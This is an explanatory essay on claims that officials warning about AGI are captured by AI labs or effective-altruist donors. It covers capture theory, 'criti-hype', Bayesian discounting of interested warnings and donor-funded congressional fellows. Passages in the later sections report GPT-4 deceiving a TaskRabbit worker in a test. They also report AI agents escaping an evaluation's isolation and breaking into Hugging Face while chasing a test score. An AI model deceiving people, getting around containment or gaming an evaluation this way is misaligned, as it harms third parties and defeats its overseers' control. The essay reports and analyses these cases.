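# Suspicion of industry and philanthropic capture when officials discuss AGI

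## Why officials who talk about AGI are suspected of speaking for someone else

Since 2023, ministers, legislators and civil servants in the United States and Britain have publicly warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term commonly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though some speakers set the bar higher or lower. Some of the warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Critics have often responded by asking whom the official is speaking for. Some say the official is repeating AI companies' marketing, while others say the official serves a small group of wealthy donors who fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

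The way the AI field developed makes it easy to accuse officials of capture by industry or philanthropy. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models and hold most of the detailed knowledge about them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes a concentration of data, computing power, expertise and funding that makes it hard even for academics to do critical research on AI without the industry's involvement. Government is no better placed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators who know much less than the firms they regulate find it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt.

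Outside the labs, a few donors paid for much of the early research on the extreme risks of AI. The largest was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. Effective altruists began with global poverty and later took up farmed animals and global catastrophes, including AI risks. Their interest in catastrophes owes much to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions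 today. On that view, preventing extinction is one of the most valuable things a donor can fund.

An official who learned about AGI from a lab has an indirect link to a company, and one who learned about it from an independent institute quite possibly has an indirect link to one of the institute's donors. An official who consulted neither can be accused of knowing nothing about the subject.

### What capture means

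Capture means steering public decisions toward the interests of a company, an industry or a donor and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who attacked the belief that governments regulate to protect the public in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

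Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas the quotas went to firms already in the business. The same argument applies to AI, since a costly licence for training large models would burden a start-up even more than the leading labs.

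To test the theory, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The pattern fits railways and farmers each pressing for their own advantage, though the link with road quality could also reflect state governments' wish to protect their highways from damage.

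This way of reasoning, from who gains to who must have arranged it, is what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out to discipline. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, they point out, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They define capture as a process by which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should do three things:

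- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the special interest;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in ways effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations of capture are proven. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". His letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Carpenter and Moss find evidence of industry intent elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airlines for decades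 and which they consider perhaps the nearest thing to a proven case.

Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, called the definition "exceptionally demanding", and the editors concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser standard, which requires that industry influence result in a policy outcome against the public interest but doesn't require separate proof of intent. Influence alone would still not count as capture, since some industry participation in policy is useful and probably unavoidable.

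Carpenter and Moss also point out that interests other than industry can capture a rule. Activists, for instance, may value safety more than the public does. Donors can therefore be accused of capture too. Capture can also weaken regulation rather than create it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An official who dismisses the risks of AGI may thus be as captured as one who stresses them, though officials who warn of the risks are suspected far more often.

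### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory barely addresses people who support a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added them to the account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their illegal trade does better when legal sellers are closed.

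Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the sharper claim that social regulation lasts when both groups want it. The Baptists supply a public justification, and the bootleggers use their expected profits to help with the politics. The two groups don't have to deceive each other or even meet. His best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, as did producers of dirty eastern coal, because it removed western coal's advantage.

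The scrubber case also suggests looking for the bootlegger in the details of a rule. Yandle observed that bootleggers care more about those details than about the rule's principle. They want a ban on Sunday sales, but not on Sunday drinking. With AI, it is easier to tell who benefits from a proposal that exempts existing models, or requires testing that only three companies can afford, than from a general statement that AGI may be dangerous.

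### Money, careers and shared outlook

The most familiar way to influence an official is with money, which can take the form of a campaign donation, a research grant, a salary paid by an outside body, or fees on which an agency depends. Companies also employ most of the lobbyists in AI policy. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry employing 85% of them.

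Career prospects are a less visible influence, because the reward comes later and nobody has to mention it. The movement of people between government and the firms it oversees is usually called the revolving door. Carpenter and Moss describe a telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in this case but not proven. The regulator may have voted sincerely, and the company may have hired someone who already agreed with it.

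Shared outlook is the hardest kind of influence to identify. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, looked beyond bribes and job offers to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2009. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, who have higher status, or who belong to their social circle. He drew partly on an experiment in which the organisers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. It is uncertain how far a result involving small sums in a laboratory applies to the drafting of bank rules, and Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influence decided a policy. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on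 Regulatory Capture*, had already written that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

It is especially hard to tell whether an official's ties have shaped their views on AGI. Kwak wrote about banks, but the mechanisms he describes do not require a profit motive. A young official who admires the researchers at an EA-funded institute and spends weekends with them could absorb their view of AI, much as a bank examiner absorbs a banker's view of credit. But people also choose friends and jobs that fit the views they already hold. Kwak cites the observation that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably already have strong views on the environment. Someone who feared AGI at university and then accepted a donor-funded post has a tie to the donor, but may hold the same opinions as before.

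### The two accusations

In the industry version of the charge, warnings about AGI serve the labs. The warnings may work as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Lee Vinsel calls criticism that adopts a technology's sales claims in this way "criti-hype". The warnings may also lead to regulatory capture of the kind George Stigler described, if frightened legislators pass rules that the leading labs can afford to follow and their rivals cannot.

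Evidence on what AI companies want from government gives the second half of this charge only limited support. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, and contacted no one then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas the classic theory predicts strict ones. The sample is small, and the lead author held a fellowship at RAND, a research organisation itself suspected of donor influence. Birhane and colleagues, who are much more hostile to the companies, found similar evidence when they coded 100 news articles for signs of capture. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. A particular lab could still be seeking a particular licence, but these findings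 suggest that the industry as a whole has put more effort into avoiding rules than into acquiring them.

The accusers sometimes have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate actors are sincere when they talk of capture, and their examples include texts by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Both had a stake in lighter rules. That does not by itself make them wrong, any more than a donor's grant makes an official wrong.

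In the philanthropic version of the charge, the official serves a donor's beliefs, and critics usually accuse the donor of fanaticism rather than greed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has described organisations tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In the same article, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replies that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health and development have for many years received much more of its money.

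A single speech by a minister can draw charges of both industry and philanthropic capture, though the two are hard to reconcile. If fear of AGI is good for the labs, then donors who spread it are helping the labs, and the labs' investors have no reason to object. If it leads to rules that hurt the labs, it is poor marketing for them. Some accusers think the people behind the warning do not believe it, while others think they believe it far too much. The accusers often want opposite remedies as well. Birhane and colleagues ask for stronger oversight of the companies, while Sacks objects to the push for it.

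Effective altruist donors and the AI labs do have real links. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and is a leading figure in effective altruism, now works at Anthropic. He once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader and EA donor later convicted of fraud, was an early investor in the company. Open Philanthropy has had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dario Amodei says that he is not part of the movement, and Karnofsky's marriage doesn't show that the movement sets the company's policy. Still, an outsider who sees the same names on both sides can reasonably wonder whether some of the people who sincerely want AI regulated also stand to profit from it.

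### Was there a tie, did it matter, and was the warning true?

Critics and defenders of an official often talk past each other because some are asking whether the official had a tie and others whether the official was captured. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias an official's judgement. An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable observer would suspect, whether or not any bias follows. Payrolls, grant databases and disclosure forms can often settle whether a tie existed, but they cannot show capture. They are still frequently enough to create perceived capture, the belief that an official is captured, which can damage trust even when it is mistaken.

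It is harder to establish whether the tie changed what the official said. Useful evidence includes what the official said before the tie began, what colleagues without one were saying at the time, and whether the official ever took a position against the interests of the company or donor. This evidence seldom proves the point either way, but there is more reason to suspect influence if the official's views changed after the money arrived than if they stayed the same.

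Whether the warning is true is a separate question that has to be settled with evidence about AI. People who stand to gain from a warning can still be right. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour big firms. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than small ones, but patients may still be better off because that proof is required. An official with no ties to anyone can also be badly mistaken about AGI.

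Carpenter and Moss require a critic who alleges capture to prove that policy moved away from the public interest. For AGI, the public interest depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is, so the critic has to address that question.

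## The argument that warnings about AGI are advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the essay, which was not about extinction, he complained about fellow critics of technology who believed companies' claims about their products and only changed the mood from hopeful to grim. He wrote that such critics "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

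Two of Vinsel's main examples concerned social media. Shoshana Zuboff argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that firms such as Google and Facebook collect data on people's behaviour to predict it and then steer it for profit. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, made a similar case through interviews with former Silicon Valley employees and an acted story about a teenager who cannot put down his phone. Vinsel objected that both largely assumed the manipulation works. The platforms make the same claim to advertisers, and he thought the evidence for it was thin. When a famous critic calls a company's ad targeting almost irresistible, the critic supports its sales pitch for free.

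Vinsel's critics may be sincere, unpaid and hostile to the company, and the company may still gain from what they write. They resemble the Baptists in Yandle's story, who helped the bootleggers without ever having to meet them. Later writers have used "criti-hype" more loosely. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which means that companies do it deliberately and to themselves. Accusing an official of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense amounts to calling the official credulous. In Jones's sense, the charge is that the official fell for a sales campaign, so the accuser needs evidence that somebody ran one.

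### From social media to chatbots

The most detailed application to AI is Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how chatbots became a sensation between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis coded the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles for recurring metaphors and stories. He found four elements in the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the models only predict plausible text. Journalists dwelt on uncanny behaviour, such as a Microsoft chatbot urging a reporter to leave his wife. The newspaper covered competition between the companies as a battle. Prominent figures spoke of AI as either an apocalypse or a near-religious calling.

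The apocalyptic strand peaked in 2023 with two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis argues that the letters drew attention to a speculative future and away from misinformation and who owns the models and data. No company paused, but politicians picked up the language. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech that September.

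Bareis gives good evidence of how people talked but weaker evidence of their motives. Public texts can't establish motive, and his sample groups company chiefs with academics such as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed both letters.

By 2026 the charge had become common. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and a way of saying "look over here" while the industry damaged the environment and exploited workers. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), wrote that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made a milder claim in *AI might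 “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that the warnings can also serve as a sales pitch.

### The argument in four premises

Few of these writers set the argument out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows:

1. People who warn that AI could destroy humanity also imply that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for technology that they believe to be extraordinarily powerful.
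3. Attention is limited, so attention to a future catastrophe comes at the expense of harms that AI already does.
4. Frightened lawmakers write rules that suit the leading labs better than their rivals or the public.

If all four hold, warnings about AGI benefit the labs, no matter who makes them. It does not follow that anyone intends the warnings as marketing, much less that the warnings are false.

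Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed a similar argument and looked for evidence on each part. They asked whether each supposed effect of existential-risk talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They found most of the argument unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the critics could fairly ask about his interests too.

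### Whether fear makes a product look powerful

The best evidence for this premise is a story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the popular version, told on American television by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the model could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a human through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this version with the transcripts of the test. The model did make up the lie about its eyesight, but the researchers had told it to hire a human, supplied a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's testing and failures, left out all of these instructions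 and help.

Omissions of this kind make a product look both more dangerous and more capable. Candour about risks may also help a company by making it seem honest. The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research going back to the 1940s in which speakers persuaded educated or sceptical audiences better when they admitted weaknesses in their own case. The columnist recalls that OpenAI held back an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it, and that the only result was more curiosity about the company.

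The same column shows how hard it is to tell a sales pitch from a plain report. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected companies. The columnist suspected marketing, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but also called the evidence unsettling, since Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. One would expect a company to restrict access whether it was advertising or had built something that criminals could use.

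The premise is true of some warnings, but not all. Swoboda and colleagues note that some warnings are about misuse, such as someone using existing language models or biological design tools to help make a weapon. A person can give that warning without portraying AI as all-powerful.

### Whether power attracts investors

Companies certainly talk about AGI when they present themselves to people with money. Altman wrote in February 2023 that the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was perhaps the most important project in history, and called it hopeful and scary. Bender has said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money" (reported in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026).

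It is much less clear that the frightening half of the message brings in money. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, the year warnings of extinction became prominent. They suggest that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time, which is a simpler explanation than fear attracting the money. Bareis did not examine investment data and names this as a limit of his study. Investors already have a reason to buy a share of a machine that can do most human work, and nobody has shown that the prospect of extinction adds to it.

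Customers and voters may react differently from investors. Fast Company cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and argues that talk of doom is a poor brand strategy. Polls of the general public don't settle whether the warnings work as advertising, because a company raising billions needs to persuade only a few hundred people. Seymour would reply that the warnings plainly haven't hurt business. That is true, but it doesn't show that they have helped, as he claims.

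### Whether fear of the future crowds out present harms

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that warnings about AI ending humanity distract from the harm AI already causes. Their examples were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that corporate labs produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had similarly declared that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

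Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

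The doom headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group still rated AI as more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

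The participants in these experiments were ordinary people who had just read a handful of headlines. Officials have limited time and fixed budgets, so an hour a minister spends on one subject is unavailable for another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the distraction claim contested because the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

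For institutions, the only evidence is the policy record, which supports the critics modestly at best. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, however, put extreme risks first. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. They accept that some distraction is possible, since regulators worried about biased data would not always fund the same things as those worried about loss of control.

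### Whether the rules favour the leading labs

The fourth premise applies Stigler's theory to AI, and it is central to David Sacks's complaint against Anthropic. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, fits it poorly. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill, which would have required safety testing and made developers of very large models legally liable for catastrophic harm. If the labs were using fear of extinction to get friendly rules, they should have welcomed the bill. Bareis, who is unsympathetic to the bill's drafters, records that large technology companies lobbied against it.

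In a better version of the premise, critics argue that the labs use grave warnings to look responsible and to keep control of their own supervision. Bender and Hanna note in Scientific American that company executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and came away with voluntary commitments, which they call toothless. This version fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that experts on AI policy feared weak rules more than strict ones. But it differs from Stigler's prediction, because strict licensing would shut out rivals and voluntary promises do not. If critics count both outcomes as proof that fear serves the labs, no outcome could count against their theory.

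### Replies to the charge

People who warn about AGI often answer that the warnings are older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might rapidly leave humans behind. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. All three wrote before OpenAI existed, so they could not have been promoting its products. Critics reply that a warning's age doesn't prove its independence, because researchers have been making extravagant claims for AI since the 1950s. They can also point out that fear of AI was part of OpenAI's founding story, since its founders set it up as a non-profit, saying the technology was too risky to leave to the profit motive.

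Many of those who warn about AGI have no product to sell. Academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside company chiefs. In a survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Critics answer that people can benefit from a warning without owning shares. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, which rejects the marketing charge, concedes that people who speak out against the labs can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Academics also attract more attention when their subject seems momentous, as Vinsel noticed with an earlier generation of critics.

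Resignations are harder to explain as advertising. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so he could criticise the industry freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested, which suggests that he gave up money by leaving.

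Jones writes that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence. He also complains that when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10%, reporters repeated the number without asking where it came from. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but not of Coxon's sincerity. Coxon gave up pay to speak, so he very probably means what he says, though he may still be wrong. Jones goes too far when he says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision. That is some evidence, although Anthropic has an interest in the figure and used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

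The last reply is that the warnings harm the labs too much to be advertising. According to Big Technology, politicians were using the latest statements by Anthropic researchers to demand hearings and pauses just when Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before selling shares. "If it’s a marketing attempt," it said, "it’s a massive failure." Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down. A critic can answer that the publicity is immediate while the harm is mostly hypothetical, since demands for a pause are common but rarely binding. This answer was stronger in 2023 than after the summer of 2026.

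### What the July 2026 incident changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and should have been isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

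The break-in weakened one part of the argument that these warnings are marketing. The essay in Quanta Magazine had argued, with good reason, that the most famous frightening stories came from staged tests in which humans wrote the scenarios. The break-in had a real victim, and Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

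The incident also bears on that essay's argument about whether AI systems can want anything. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that this is an assumption about intelligence and describes human behavior poorly, since a person sent to fetch coffee does not start by seizing the world's resources. Yet she accepted that systems with access to, say, a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so in pursuit of a test score and needed no will to survive.

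The episode doesn't show that AI could kill everyone. Big Technology treats it as a glimpse of how the danger might arise, but still describes the percentages quoted by lab employees as guesswork. The labs also still have an interest in looking powerful, and a product that can break into another company is impressive. Seymour and Serazio both published their versions of the charge after the attack. But it has become harder to separate present harms from imaginary ones, because autonomous agents that escape control now count as both.

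### What a warning from an interested source is worth

People who make the marketing argument can easily commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Bareis even recommends something close to this as a tactic. He writes that any engagement with hype spreads it, so critics should ignore those who spread it or attack their legitimacy as speakers. This may be sensible advice about whom to invite onto a television programme, but it doesn't help an official judge whether the warning is true.

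Still, the source of a claim matters when the listener has no means of checking it. Most officials are in that position with AGI, and a little arithmetic shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous. An independent scientist would warn her with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, her belief after hearing the scientist's warning should be

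(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47%.

Now suppose that the warning comes from a lab that gains from looking powerful. It too would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, but it would also warn with probability 0.6 if there were none. Her belief should then be

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62, or about 13%.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The lab's interest makes its warning much weaker evidence, because the minister would probably have heard it even if there were no danger. Her belief in the danger still rises, from 10% to 13%, so the warning is not evidence of safety. Even if the lab cared nothing for the truth, as Bareis believes of those who spread hype, and warned equally often whether or not the danger was real, her belief would stay at 10%.

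The result also depends heavily on whether warnings make the lab money. If they cost it money instead, the lab might warn with a probability of only 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.02 when it is not. Her belief would then rise to about 63%, higher than after the independent scientist's warning. People who call the warnings advertising and people who call them confessions disagree mainly about whether the warnings make or lose money for the labs. The evidence on investment and regulation doesn't yet settle this, and the answer may differ between a chief executive and an employee who resigns.

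Suppose next that the minister repeats the lab's briefing in a speech. A listener who has already heard the lab should keep their belief at 13%, because the minister would have given the same speech whether or not the danger was real. Ten ministers repeating the same briefing would add no more evidence, though the public might see them as a consensus. If the minister first asks scientists outside the lab to test the claim, and they are as reliable as the independent scientist and do not share the lab's errors, their agreement would raise the listener's belief from 13% to about 54%.

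## Philanthropy-funded technology fellows in Congress, 2023

On 13 October 2023 Politico published a report by Brendan Bordelon about AI specialists working in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity whose main backer was Open Philanthropy, paid their salaries. According to Bordelon, the Horizon fellows were close to a network, backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to the leading AI companies, that was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that Congress would neglect the harms AI was already causing. The report supported suspicions of both philanthropic and industry capture, since the fellows might be serving a donor's beliefs and, through the donor, the labs.

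Congress had borrowed experts in this way long before anyone there worried about AGI. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Travis Moore, a former House staffer, recalls being "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up". He founded TechCongress, a non-profit that pays technologists to spend a year in a congressional office, and modelled it on a foundation's programme for health professionals. It has placed 140 people. One of them helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, work that a large technology company would probably not have wanted to fund.

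### From the donors to the host office

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded the fellowship with a $2,869,940 award in January 2022, listed as *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy had advertised placements of six or twelve months for people who wanted to work on "high-priority emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology". It supported 15 people in the first class. The award comes to about $191,000 per fellow, but it also covered other costs of running the programme.

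Horizon did not yet exist as a separate body, so Open Philanthropy recommended grants directly to the fellows and to some of their host organisations. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had no experience of running a non-profit and no charitable status. Open Philanthropy therefore agreed to incubate the project until he could set up an organisation, and then gave Horizon launch grants. Zwetsloot had earlier worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months, and had then helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy.

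Once Horizon was independent, it gave each new group of fellows about ten weeks of part-time training. Fellows and host offices then interviewed each other, and if both agreed, the fellow worked there full time for a year or two. Horizon paid the fellow, so the office gained a specialist without spending its own staff budget. The base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates.

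Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times that amount. Horizon had other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and Zwetsloot said it needed to raise money widely. But the size of the 2023 gift made the couple behind Good Ventures by far Horizon's most important known backers when Bordelon was writing.

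*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter about the Politico report, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. That word is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had published the size of the 2022 award, the names of the fellows and where they went to work. However, few people outside Washington would have known to look for this information.

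### Where the fellows worked

Bordelon's list of host offices overlapped closely with the group of legislators then working on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was directing an inquiry into how Congress should regulate the technology. His three main partners, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had a fellow who had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

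Much less is public about what the fellows did each day. Zwetsloot cited work on equity audits of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One of the first fellows helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. None of this sounds like a campaign about extinction, but Zwetsloot naturally picked examples that reflected well on the programme.

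Horizon's own profiles of two fellows, which the Washington Examiner later found, describe work closer to the donors' interests. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had worked at the Commerce Department bureau that administers such controls, studying how they might reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Many effective altruists favour restricting sales of advanced chips to China, but so do national security hawks who have no interest in effective altruism. The profiles give no sign that either fellow changed their office's position. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships, so an outside funder's choice of fellows can affect who works in government long after the funding ends.

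### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

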